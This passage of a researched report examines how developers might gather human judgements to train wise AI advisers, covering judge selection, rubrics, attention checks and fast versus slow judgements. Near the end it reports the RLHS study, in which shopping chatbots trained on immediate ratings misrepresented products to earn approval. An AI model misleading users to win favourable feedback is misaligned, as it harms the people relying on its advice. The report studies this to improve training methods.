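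These findings are good evidence against giving extra weight to a philosopher's quick verdict. A philosopher may be more useful for finding flaws in other judges' rationales. The developer can ask a nurse how soon the mother will be unsafe alone without assuming that the nurse knows what the daughter owes her mother. Professionals, including psychiatrists, also disagree among themselves. The developer should show every judge, including the experts, the cases in a random order and vary the wording between judges.

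### People nominated as wise

A developer might instead look for wise people directly, whatever their profession. *More on the MORE Life Experience Model* reports that a sample of the general population contains few highly wise people. Psychologists therefore often ask the public to nominate wise people.

Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, advertised in newspapers and on the radio in the Austrian province of Carinthia for nominations of wise people. They received 82 names, excluding self-nominations, and 47 of the nominees took part. In a test called the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, each participant thought aloud about what someone could do after realising they had not achieved what they once wanted. Trained students then scored the answers from 1 to 7 on five criteria, including knowledge of how to handle life's problems, tolerance of other people's values and recognition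 of uncertainty.

The nominees averaged 3.17, and 47 other people of similar age and gender averaged 2.62. The gap is about half a standard deviation, so if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other group about 65% of the time. The nominees were also better educated and had larger vocabularies. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.057). Nominees also scored higher on three questionnaires, and the adjustment made little difference to those results, but they rely on people's descriptions of their own wisdom. The researchers add that some nominators barely knew the person they named.

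A more selective process did better in *People nominated as wise*, a 1995 study from Berlin. A panel considered 156 people and chose 21 public figures, none of them psychologists. These nominees did as well as clinical psychologists, who had the best results in earlier studies, and excelled on a question about a friend who is considering suicide. But the earlier psychologists had averaged only 3.8 out of 7, and the Berlin researchers call an answer wise only if it scores above about 5 on every criterion.

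Nominations also depend on who makes them. When Glück's group asked for nominations of wise people in 2008, some Carinthians named associates of Jörg Haider, a right-wing nationalist politician who had recently died. The researchers would never have considered these people wise, and wondered how far anyone's idea of wisdom reflects their own politics. Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher (2019), in *Wisdom and value orientations*, asked 160 students to fill in a values questionnaire for themselves, then again as they thought the wisest person they could name would. Students on the left, in the centre and on the right all expected a wise person to care about others and think independently, but right-wing students expected a wise person to value equality and justice for all people less than other students did. Political group accounted for about 19% of the variation in answers to that question.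 Only 23 of the students were right-wing, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

That shared core is useful for the daughter, since almost everyone thinks a wise person would care about her and her mother. But a team that picks its own sages will probably pick people who share its view of family duty. It would be safer to take nominations from people with different politics and backgrounds, then have each nominee judge a few trial cases. Some judgements will still be poor. Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?* quotes the psychologist Howard Nusbaum's view that stress, fatigue and frustration too easily derail anyone's wisdom.

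### A separate model for each wise person

If wise people can be found, the developer still has to decide whether to pool their judgements. Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, a prize-winning entry in the 2024 competition, argues against it. He compares four approaches:

- The direct approach trains one model on examples and ratings from many people, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.
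- The principled approach first works out what wisdom is, then trains a model to follow the principles. Leong doubts that anyone would finish the first step.
- The scattergun approach has a model pick suitable sayings and anecdotes from a fixed collection. This limits the harm it can do, but also the help it can give.
- Imitation learning, which he favours, trains a separate model on each person whom the developer considers wise.

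For imitation learning, he would start with a model trained on internet text, then train it on good philosophical writing and serious conversations, then on material from all the chosen people. Finally, he would make a version for each person, perhaps by adding a small set of parameters to the shared model. A user could consult several of these versions, or have them discuss a problem with each other.

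One of Leong's reasons is that a person's views tend to be consistent with each other. Warren Buffett may give wise advice on getting rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual growth, but a mixture of the two could be foolish. A judge who puts family first might tell the daughter to move in with her mother and accept a smaller career, while one who puts work first might tell her to pay for good care. Either plan could succeed, but a model trained on both judgements might suggest that she halve her hours and travel constantly, and she could fail at both her job and caring for her mother. Choi and colleagues found that compromises are often popular, so pooling judgements won't always produce such bad advice. Leong also concedes that sceptics may find even the wisest people very inconsistent.

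Leong also thinks imitation is easier to check. It can take years to find out whether advice is wise, but a developer can simply ask a nurse whether they would give it. With a dead author, the developer can hold back some of the writings and test whether the model predicts them. Such checks help to catch over-optimization, and he considers it less dangerous for a model to fool people about what someone would say than about what is true. However, the nurse's agreement doesn't show that the advice is wise, because the nurse could be wrong.

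His other main reason is openness. Every developer decides whose views count, but a list of named people makes that decision obvious, and a rival project can publish a different list. Users who see the models disagree may also trust them less blindly.

This approach is difficult in practice because the wisest people may refuse permission, and few of them have left enough suitable material. A living person can answer the questions on which the model's predictions are least certain, reconsider judgements that contradict each other, and write out steps that normally seem too obvious to mention. If the author is dead, scholars could guess at the answers, or the developer could train a different model for each rival interpretation.

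The amount of work is also a problem. If each answer took two hours, one person would need 13 years of full-time work to write as many as InstructGPT's contractors did, which was about 13,000. Imitating someone might take far fewer examples, especially if they have already written a lot, but Leong reports no experiment that shows how many. He calls his ratings of the four approaches "hot-takes". He still finds imitation promising, but has since broadened his research because he thinks it would be arrogant to claim to know the one true path without much more investigation.

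PRISM offers some support for having several models, since no single model was the favourite of most people. But its simulated panels also show the danger in Leong's plan. A handful of sages is a very small panel, and if they share a background, people from other backgrounds may get advice that suits them less. A representative sample protects against this, though it can't ensure that anyone in it has thought carefully. A reasonable way to combine the two would be to use a representative sample to find out which outlooks exist, and then recruit a thoughtful person who holds each one.

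### People who live with the consequences

The mother, the daughter and the brother will all live with the result and know things that outsiders would overlook. A developer can't ask them before they write in, but can recruit people who have been in their positions: former carers, people with early dementia, and siblings who lived nearby. The experiments cited in *ASIDE* suggest that asking such people directly works better than having other judges imagine their views.

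The evidence for this group is mostly indirect. In PRISM's simulations, excluding a group from the panel tended to produce a worse choice for that group. But those groups were demographic and the choice was between chatbots, so the result doesn't show that former carers give better advice about care.

However, former carers know how their own decision turned out, so they are prone to outcome bias. Knowable Magazine describes a 2017 study by Nic Weststrate and Judith Glück in which people who saw a hard experience as all for the best tended to be happier, but not necessarily wiser. People who examined the experience to understand themselves scored higher on wisdom. The developer could therefore ask former carers what they would do differently now. It could also recruit some who kept their jobs, since a carers' charity might mostly know people who resigned.

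### How many judges for each case

Suppose the developer can pay for 2,000 hours of expert time and each judgement takes two hours. The developer can then collect 1,000 judgements, and the more it collects on each case, the fewer cases it can cover. The table uses the formula for the standard error of a proportion to compare the options when experts in general would split 60/40 on a case.

| Judges per case | Cases covered | Standard error of the share | Chance that most judges take the less common side |
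|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.49 | 40% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.22 | 32% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.11 | 13%, plus a 12% chance of a tie |

Going from one judge per case to five cuts the number of cases by four-fifths and still leaves nearly a one-in-three chance of a misleading majority. Twenty judges per case reveal disagreement much more reliably, but 50 cases cover few of the situations people face. If the aim is to teach a model general patterns, 1,000 cases with one judge each may be better, because the quirks of individual judges partly cancel out over many similar cases. That only works if the developer assigns judges at random. If nurses judge all the medical cases and the public judges all the family ones, differences between judges can't be separated from differences between cases.

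A design that mixes the two avoids the worst problems of each. The developer could give 600 cases one judge each and 20 important cases, including the daughter's, twenty judges each, which also comes to 1,000 judgements. The twenty judges for each important case could be five members of the public, five professionals, five people nominated as wise and five former carers. With only five judges from each group, the standard error within a group is again 0.22, so only very large differences between groups would be detectable in a single case, though smaller ones might show up across all 20.

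### Consent, pay and conflicts of interest

PRISM had approval from an ethics board, obtained informed consent and replaced names with codes. It acknowledges that privacy risks remain, because people discussed sensitive subjects. The risk is greater with former carers, because their rationales may describe a parent who never agreed to take part. Someone with early dementia may be able to consent today but not in a year, so the developer should ask at the start about any later use.

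Leong's approach needs broader consent, because a person who agrees to judge 50 cases has not agreed to a model being used to produce answers in their name on every subject. They should know who can use the model, and be able to correct or withdraw it. Withdrawal is simpler if each person has a separate set of parameters than if one shared model is trained on everyone's judgements.

Pay affects who takes part. PRISM paid £9 an hour, and Glück and colleagues paid €70 for questionnaires and two interviews that averaged an hour and a half each. Paying for 2,000 hours would cost £18,000 at PRISM's rate and £120,000 at £60 an hour, which might be closer to what a senior professional would expect. Paying for time is safer than paying for each judgement, which rewards haste. Kirk and colleagues point out that the people whose feedback makes AI systems work don't usually share in the profits.

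Payment can influence the answers too. Leong worries that people who are paid will say what the developer wants to hear, although he thinks paying people to be themselves is better than applying a company's idea of a good answer. Other interests are easier to miss. A nurse employed by a home-care company may be quick to recommend home care, and a brother may be thinking about the sale of his mother's house. The developer should ask judges about such interests before they see a case, and store the answers with each judgement so that anyone using the data can check whether the interests influenced the judgements.

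## Asking for verdicts, rankings or criteria

Suppose twenty people have agreed to judge the daughter's case, and the developer has to decide what to ask them. A judge can take just a minute to say what the daughter should do, but might need half an hour to list what a good reply to her would contain. The table shows the advantages and drawbacks of each format.

| Format | What a judge might give | What it captures | What it loses |
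|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Don't resign yet" | The conclusion, cheaply enough to ask many people | Reasons, doubts and any option not on offer |
| Rating | 70 out of 100 for one reply | Whether a reply is good enough | Comparability, since some judges mark harshly |
| Ranking | Reply C, then A, D and B | Which replies are better than others | How good any of them is, and why |
| Probability | 80% that the mother can live at home for another year | How sure the judge is | Questions that no event will settle |
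| Written answer | The whole reply | Content and tone, including points nobody else raised | Other replies that would be as good |
| Edit | A draft reply with a paragraph on unpaid leave added | Exactly where the draft falls short | Ideas that would need a different draft |
| Rubric | 3 points for asking what the mother wants | The standard behind a preference, in a form others can check | How well the parts of a reply fit together |

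Ratings and rankings make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose one judge gives four replies 90, 80, 70 and 60, and a harsher judge gives the same replies 60, 40, 30 and 10. Their rankings are identical, and only the ratings suggest that the harsher judge would be unhappy to see most of these replies sent. But perhaps that judge never gives high marks, and the developer would have to check the judge's ratings on other cases to find out.

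The options people are given affect their verdicts and, slightly, what those verdicts suggest they care about. Choi and colleagues found that people often prefer a compromise when one is offered. They also used a model to classify the values behind each choice. In the cases about advising a person, adding a compromise and a reframed option to the original two raised the share of wisdom among the chosen values by 5.8 percentage points and lowered the share of justice by 3.7 points.

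Probabilities work best for the factual parts of a decision, because the developer can score them later. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A nurse who gives an 80% chance that the mother can live at home for another year scores 0.04 if she does and 0.64 if she doesn't. If the nurse believes 80%, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming to be certain would raise it to 0.20, so the nurse does best by being honest. No event will settle whether the daughter ought to resign, so a judge who is "80% sure" of that is only describing a feeling of confidence. That feeling is still worth recording, because the verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge was nearly certain or almost undecided.

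Editing a draft is quicker than writing an answer, and the versions before and after the edit also form a comparison. But people who edit will probably keep most of the draft's structure. If the draft discusses only resigning or staying, the edited reply may too.

### Replies that are too alike

Judges can't express a preference in a ranking unless the replies differ on it. If all four replies tell the daughter to protect her career and hire help, a judge who thinks she should move home can only pick the least bad one.

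Language models produce such uniform sets by default. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among prepared replies to everyday prompts. Some replies were secular and others traditional, and some stressed self-expression while others stressed economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the replies of 21 language models to the same prompts did not. In English, almost all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the range they covered matched only 41% of people's preferences.

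Developers usually get several replies by running one model repeatedly with some randomness, or by running several models. When Zhang and colleagues ran models repeatedly, on average only 15% of four-reply sets included a traditional reply, and 30% included one that stressed security. When they instead asked each model to write four replies together "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

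They also tested whether this variety helps a model to learn. Using prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o pick whichever reply best fitted a chosen value, such as tradition, and trained Llama models on its picks. When the picks came from PRISM's own replies, which 21 models had written, the trained models' replies fitted the value better than the original models' replies only about half the time, as they would by chance. When the picks came from varied replies by a single model, the trained models did better about 70% to 90% of the time. This is good evidence that a developer can't make up for uniform replies by using more models. It doesn't show that people would prefer the trained models, because GPT-4o both made the picks and scored the results.

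Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinions differ on a single question. For the opening prompt of each conversation, judges chose among three varied replies and one ordinary reply from Llama.

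For the daughter, a developer could ask a model for four replies, each starting from a different concern: her duty to her mother, her career, her finances or her mother's wishes. People who hold each view should read the replies before any judge does, because the model might caricature their view.

### Criteria from the public

Even with varied replies, a ranking doesn't show why people preferred one reply to another. They may have preferred it for its advice, or because it was shorter. OpenAI has tried to find out by asking people for criteria as well as rankings.

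OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the survey that the criteria come from. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on which people's values differ. They ranked four replies to each prompt by their own preference and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

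OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. It adopted some of these and deferred or rejected others. It didn't ask participants whether the proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged each difference in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would give them more time to deliberate.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the survey's criteria into a dataset. After ranking the replies to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10. A positive rating meant a reply should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should not, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw.

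The researchers used language models to remove entries that weren't criteria, such as "I like this", and entries that contradicted themselves, such as one asking the model to be neutral and also take a side. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt.

CoVal has two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. For CoVal-core, a language model rewrote every criterion as something a reply should do, merged duplicates, and selected up to four highly rated criteria for each prompt that were compatible with each other. People then reviewed the results. About 95% of prompts have four criteria, and the rest have two or three.

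#### How the scoring works

In CoVal-full, the weight of a criterion is its mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total that any reply could achieve:

score = Σ (mean rating × n^¼) for the criteria met / highest achievable total

Suppose 16 people rate "asks what the mother wants" at +6 on average, and one person writes "suggests a trial period of leave" and rates it +8. The first criterion's weight is 6 times the fourth root of 16, which is 12. The second criterion's weight is 8, because only one person rated it. A reply that meets both gets the full 20 points, and one that only asks what the mother wants scores 12/20, or 0.6. If 16 people also rate "tells her that a good child would resign" at −5 on average, that criterion's weight is −10. The highest achievable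 total is still 20, because the best reply would avoid that line. A reply that asks what the mother wants but also includes the line scores (12 − 10)/20, or 0.1.

The fourth root grows slowly, so a single participant can have a lot of influence. One person's own criterion, rated +10, gets a weight of 10, while a criterion that 16 people rate +4 gets a weight of only 8. The mean also hides conflict. Suppose one criterion is that the reply should tell the daughter she owes her mother this care, and 4 of 16 people rate it +9 while the other 12 rate it −6. The mean is −2.25 and the weight is −4.5, so a reply loses points for doing what a quarter of the judges strongly wanted.

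CoVal-core is simpler to score: a reply's score is the share of the core criteria it meets.

#### How well the criteria predict preferences

For a follow-up study, the researchers recruited 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the survey and 297 were new. Each person saw up to 20 of 140 prompts and ranked three replies to each. One was the reply the original participants had liked best. The other two were a language model's rewrites of that reply, one adding criteria from the rubric and one making it generally clearer and more helpful.

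Both versions of CoVal predicted a little over 60% of individual choices between two replies, compared with 50% by chance. They were better at predicting the whole group's average ranking, where the full version put 75% of pairs in the right order and the core version 76%. The group is easier to predict because averaging partly cancels out the differences between individuals. Predictions were also more reliable when the two replies' scores were far apart.

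These results support using criteria, with some reservations. Most of the raters had helped write the rubrics, although the result for individual choices also held for new raters. And 60% is only modestly better than chance, so the scores would often be wrong about what a particular person prefers.

The two versions gave similar results, but the study measured agreement with the crowd, so it couldn't detect whether pruning had removed views that few people hold. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. One of their examples is a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the full version, the response should include relevant Islamic context, while under another it should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version drops both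 but keeps a criterion that the response should mention effects on gender equality, which someone who wanted only the economics might consider commentary. A developer who trains on the core version should therefore keep the full one and check whose criteria were removed.

Criteria have the advantage that people can argue about them one at a time. In another example, a parent wants help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion is that the model should encourage the parent to express unconditional love. GPT-5's thinking version met this criterion, but its chat version didn't. A developer who disagrees with the criterion can delete it and rescore the replies, which would be impossible with only a ranking.

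The six ready-made criteria may have steered what participants thought about, and a model trained on the scores could learn to write long replies that address every criterion superficially. Longer rubrics also produce lower scores because a reply has more requirements to meet, so scores aren't directly comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria.

### Criteria from experts

Professionals should be able to write better criteria than casual survey participants, at least for their own field. Developers can see how this works in practice in two large datasets.

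For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases. In 58.6% of the cases an AI advises someone, and in the rest it must act itself. Each case has 20 to 49 criteria, weighted from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (essential). A second expert reviewed each case's criteria and could add, edit or remove them.

In one case, which resembles the daughter's, someone asks whether to keep away from an ageing, alcoholic father who has nobody else. A reply earns 3 points for noting that constant support can wear down the person giving it, 3 for offering a practical way forward, and 2 for asking whether others could share the burden. It loses 2 points for dismissing any special duty to family. The total is converted to a scale on which a reply scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets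 every negative criterion and no positive one.

If these were the only four criteria, their weights would total 10, ignoring signs. A reply that offered a practical way forward and didn't dismiss family duty, but met neither of the other two criteria, would get 3 + 2 = 5 of the 10, a score of 50. An empty reply would score 20 because it didn't dismiss family duty, but would score 0 under CoVal's rule.

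Long replies have more chances to meet criteria, so MoReBench also reports a score corrected for length, which is the average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters in a reply. This halves the score of a model whose replies average 2,000 characters. The correction is crude, because some of the extra length might be useful to the person asking.

MoReBench tested whether its rubrics favoured one side. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote strong arguments for one conclusion and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance. This suggests that a developer can reward careful reasoning about a contested case, such as the daughter's choice, without rewarding a particular answer.

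#### How far experts agree

Two experts independently checked whether models' replies met MoReBench's criteria. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. But experts who agree on whether a reply meets a criterion might still choose different criteria or weight them differently.

The developers of HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that Gunjal and colleagues used, worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HealthBench's criteria have weights from −10 to +10. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether a reply met one of 34 shared criteria. Usually two physicians judged each reply against a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

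Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the medical question itself was unsettled and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. This is encouraging for developers, who can supply missing facts more easily than they can settle open medical questions. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a fuller description of the daughter's case won't remove most of the disagreement.

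#### Whether experts write good criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, criticise MoReBench's rubrics. The philosophers who wrote the rubrics were told to write criteria that most good replies would reflect, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the dataset against this rule and rewrite those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. In total, 44% of the criteria changed. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

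A thoughtful reply can lose points when it is scored against a list of criteria. In MoReBench's own example, a climber named Alex shows signs of altitude sickness on a Himalayan expedition, and his friend Maya, a physiologist, wants to go on. One criterion gives 2 points for conceding that continuing might better respect Maya's advocacy for Alex, but a good answer could easily omit this.

The higher scores don't necessarily mean that the new rubrics are better, though, because general criteria are easier to meet and some rise was inevitable. After the rewrite, every model scored between 84 and 92, and a small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored almost as well as GPT-5.4. In training, a criterion that every reply meets adds the same amount to every reward, so the model learns nothing from it. A developer needs criteria that a good reply to the daughter would meet and a mediocre one would often miss.

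Zhu and Lazar also had models write their own rubrics. Those from three leading models covered between 84% and 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, as judged by another model. Among the points that only one side made, the models' rubrics more often required balanced framing, practical steps, and a distinction between fact and assumption, while the philosophers more often raised particular consequences, such as effects on a career or on trust between people.

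This suggests having a model draft the general criteria and asking experts for the specific ones. A model will produce "acknowledges uncertainty about how the illness will progress", but it may take a dementia nurse to suggest "asks whether the mother still manages her own medication". Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics a model wrote without reference answers led to worse training, which is another reason to keep experts involved. But a model's draft could narrow what the experts consider, so it would be better to collect their ideas before showing them the draft.

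### Instructions

The same judge can give different answers depending on what the instructions ask for. OpenAI asked survey participants for their own preferences. MoReBench asked philosophers for criteria that suit most good replies, and told reviewers to remove any that assume claims many moral philosophers reject. Someone who believes that children must care for their parents could write "tells her to go home to her mother" in OpenAI's survey, but a MoReBench reviewer would probably delete it. Preferences are useful for learning how opinions differ, while criteria like MoReBench's are useful for teaching a model what to consider. A developer who needs both should collect them separately and label them.

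MoReBench's other instructions would help with any rubric. Each criterion should cover one point, and a grader should be able to judge it with a yes or no. "Is sensitive and mentions leave" breaks both rules. A reviewer could split it into "acknowledges that she is afraid of letting her mother down" and "mentions unpaid leave".

Judges also need a way to say that they don't know. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collects preferences about how AI agents handle private information, offers five degrees of preference and an option to mark a case as unsure or in need of review. Its judges can see an AI-written comparison of the two replies only after they have submitted their own preference and explanation, so the comparison doesn't influence their initial preference.

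### Attention checks and chatbots

Some judges will click through the cases without reading them. A common safeguard is an attention check, an item that tells the judge which answer to select. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, put three such checks in every batch of 30 posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two. Zhang and colleagues trained every judge beforehand, used attention checks, and had people audit the written explanations.

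These checks catch careless people, but a chatbot can pass them easily. That matters more for advice than for most data. If judges paste in a chatbot's answers, the adviser learns from another model while the developer believes the answers came from people. The judges will also seem to agree more than they do, because chatbots' answers are less varied than people's.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated how often paid survey participants use chatbots to write their answers. In July and August 2025 they paid 250 people to complete a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, a website where people do paid studies, appeared to have used a chatbot for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a similar website. They had no independent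 proof of who had used one, and couldn't distinguish people who polished their own answer from people who generated the whole thing. Even so, the gap is so large that the choice of website is probably the most important precaution against chatbot-written answers.

Other precautions had less effect. The researchers asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and none appeared to, but AI use on Prolific was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use but led to worse answers. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and including attention checks that people answer in their own words, since chatbots answer these in recognisable ways.

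*Whose Assessment of Distress?* told participants not to use AI and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. At the screening stage, this check and others removed 38% of the people who started. A rule like this may also exclude honest people, such as those who copy text into a translator. If the developer wants judges from many countries, it should provide translations first.

For the daughter's case, the developer can more simply talk to each of the twenty judges on a video call while they read the case and answer. This would be too expensive for 233,319 comparisons, but it is affordable for twenty people who each spend two hours on a decision.

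## Recording how a judgement changes with time

Suppose one of the twenty judges reads the full version of the daughter's case and decides within a minute that she should resign. An hour later, the judge has worked out what six months' unpaid leave would cost her and thinks she should try that first. A developer who stores only the final verdict loses the first reaction and the reason it changed, which could teach a model what people overlook when they hurry. Fast judgements also cost less to collect, so if they predict slow ones well enough, the developer can get more from the same budget.

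### Predicting slow judgements from fast ones

The main test of this idea was a project by researchers at the University of Oxford and Ought, an organisation that wanted to use machine learning to help people deliberate. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that a judgement requiring five hours of thought and research yields only one training label. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to reduce the time needed by combining a few slow judgements with many fast ones.

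Suppose, for example, that a group of judges gives both fast and slow judgements on the daughter's case. Half of those who first say "resign" later recommend leave, while nine in ten of those who first say "take leave" still recommend it after long thought. For a similar case, the developer collects only fast judgements, and 30% of the judges say "resign" while 70% say "take leave". If people change their minds at the same rates, 78% (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) would recommend leave after long thought.

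Evans and colleagues asked people to answer with probabilities in two tasks. In the estimation task, people judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the fact-checking task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web.

A timer divided each question into stages. For estimation, people had 15 seconds to give a fast judgement, another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 seconds to revise that into a slow one. For fact-checking, the stages lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People could finish early, so some of the "slow" judgements took less than half a minute.

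The researchers found volunteers through social media. They collected 18,577 estimation judgements from 619 people on 2,379 questions, and 7,974 fact-checking judgements from 594 people on 1,769 statements.

They wrote h(q, u, t) for the probability that user u gives on question q at stage t, where t is 0 for fast, 1 for medium and 2 for slow. An algorithm makes a prediction ĥ(q, u, 2) of each slow judgement in a test set T, and the aim is to make the mean squared error as small as possible:

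error = (1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

This works like the Brier score, except that the target is what the person concludes, whether or not it is true. The method could therefore apply to questions with no correct answer.

To imitate a developer who can collect only a few slow judgements, the researchers removed most of them from the training data. In the sparsest version, they kept all three stages for only 3% of person-question pairs, the fast and medium judgements for another 7%, and only the fast judgement for the remaining 90%. If everyone had used the full time, the estimation data in this version would have taken about a tenth as long to collect as the complete data.

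| Method | Estimation, all slow labels | Estimation, most removed | Fact-checking, all slow labels | Fact-checking, most removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering, which looks for people with similar answers | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

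With all the slow labels, the regression's error on estimation was 29% lower than the error from always guessing 50%. With few slow labels, it was 17% lower, so the regression kept about three-fifths of its advantage. On fact-checking, the reductions were only 10% and 7%. Even the best result in the table, a squared error of roughly 0.098, means that predictions typically missed by about 31 percentage points.

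These results only weakly support the idea. For most of the test questions, the researchers also hid the person's own fast judgement, so they were mainly testing whether other people's answers help to predict someone's slow judgement. They also didn't compare the mixed data with slow judgements alone at the same cost, a comparison that a developer with a fixed budget needs.

An earlier pilot, described in Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment*, comes closer to answering that question. Evans compared spending most of a budget on the quickest judgements with spending a larger share of the same budget on slower ones. He concluded that giving people time for research or calculation helped the models. A developer therefore shouldn't spend nearly the whole budget on the quickest judgements, even though they are the cheapest.

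### Why the dataset was unsuitable

Evans and colleagues thought their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, and explained why in enough detail to help anyone who tries again.

Their first problem was that fast and slow judgements were too similar. In the four-stage pilot, only 12% of fact-checking judgements crossed the 50% line between the first and second stages, 11% between the second and third, and 5% between the third and fourth. People also left much of their time unused. Evans and colleagues recommend a task that requires more thought and in which each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer. The daughter's case fits, because a judge can reread it, work out a budget and then find out how early dementia usually progresses. It would need far longer than the eight minutes allowed for fact-checking. Before paying for hundreds of slow judgements, the developer should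 run a small pilot to check that verdicts actually change.

The staged timer may have kept the judgements similar, since people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. A developer can test for this by having some judges skip the fast stage. If their slow judgements differ from everyone else's, asking for a fast judgement first has affected the slow one.

Second, real differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer. The researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally skilled, and the regression did well even though it ignored who was answering. The remedy is to give each judge some practice cases and then many more cases to judge. Going from five questions to 50 would cut the standard error of a person's measured accuracy by about two-thirds.

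The answers also contained little information, because most people gave 95% to 100% on easy questions and 50% to 55% on hard ones. This is another reason to offer the daughter's judges more than two options and to ask them to write a few words.

Third, each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. Evans and colleagues suggested collecting millions of questions with mostly fast judgements, or choosing a task where a model's earlier training on text would help.

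The project's largest limitation for training AI advisers is that both tasks had factual answers. The researchers tried a third task, asking scientists how useful a machine learning paper would be for their own research, but volunteers supplied too little data to use. The project therefore provides no evidence that fast judgements predict slow ones when the question is partly about values. A developer who wants slow judgements on questions like the daughter's will probably have to pay people to make them.

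### What language models change

The project's public code repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, still offers the data, but nobody seems to have directly repeated the experiment with current language models. A repeat would be worthwhile because these models can use the wording of a question in a way that the 2018 algorithms couldn't. Evans and colleagues estimated how much this might help by giving a simple predictor the true answer to each question. On fact-checking, its error was 0.112, compared with 0.123 for the best ordinary method. A language model that can tell which statements are true should get some of this benefit. The daughter's question has no such answer, so a model would have to learn how people reconsider.

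The closest recent work collects feedback both before and after people find out how a decision turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping chatbots on feedback given right after the conversation, and others on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution. Another language model played the customer during training.

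The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who rated them from 1 to 5. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged 3.74 straight after the conversation, but 2.65 once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. The chatbot trained on delayed feedback averaged 3.69 and then 3.71. With the first chatbot, 64% of people regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the second. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward a chatbot for misleading people, at least in a simple shopping task.

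A developer can reveal facts that were already settled at the time of the decision, such as whether the daughter's firm really offers leave, without going against the earlier advice to hide outcomes from judges. The buyers learned a fact of this kind, which had been true all along and which the chatbot had misrepresented. Her mother's fall in January, by contrast, was partly a matter of luck. For events that depend on chance, it would be better to show judges several possible futures in proportion to how likely they are. Liang and colleagues' theory likewise averages over possible outcomes.

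### Asking again after days or weeks

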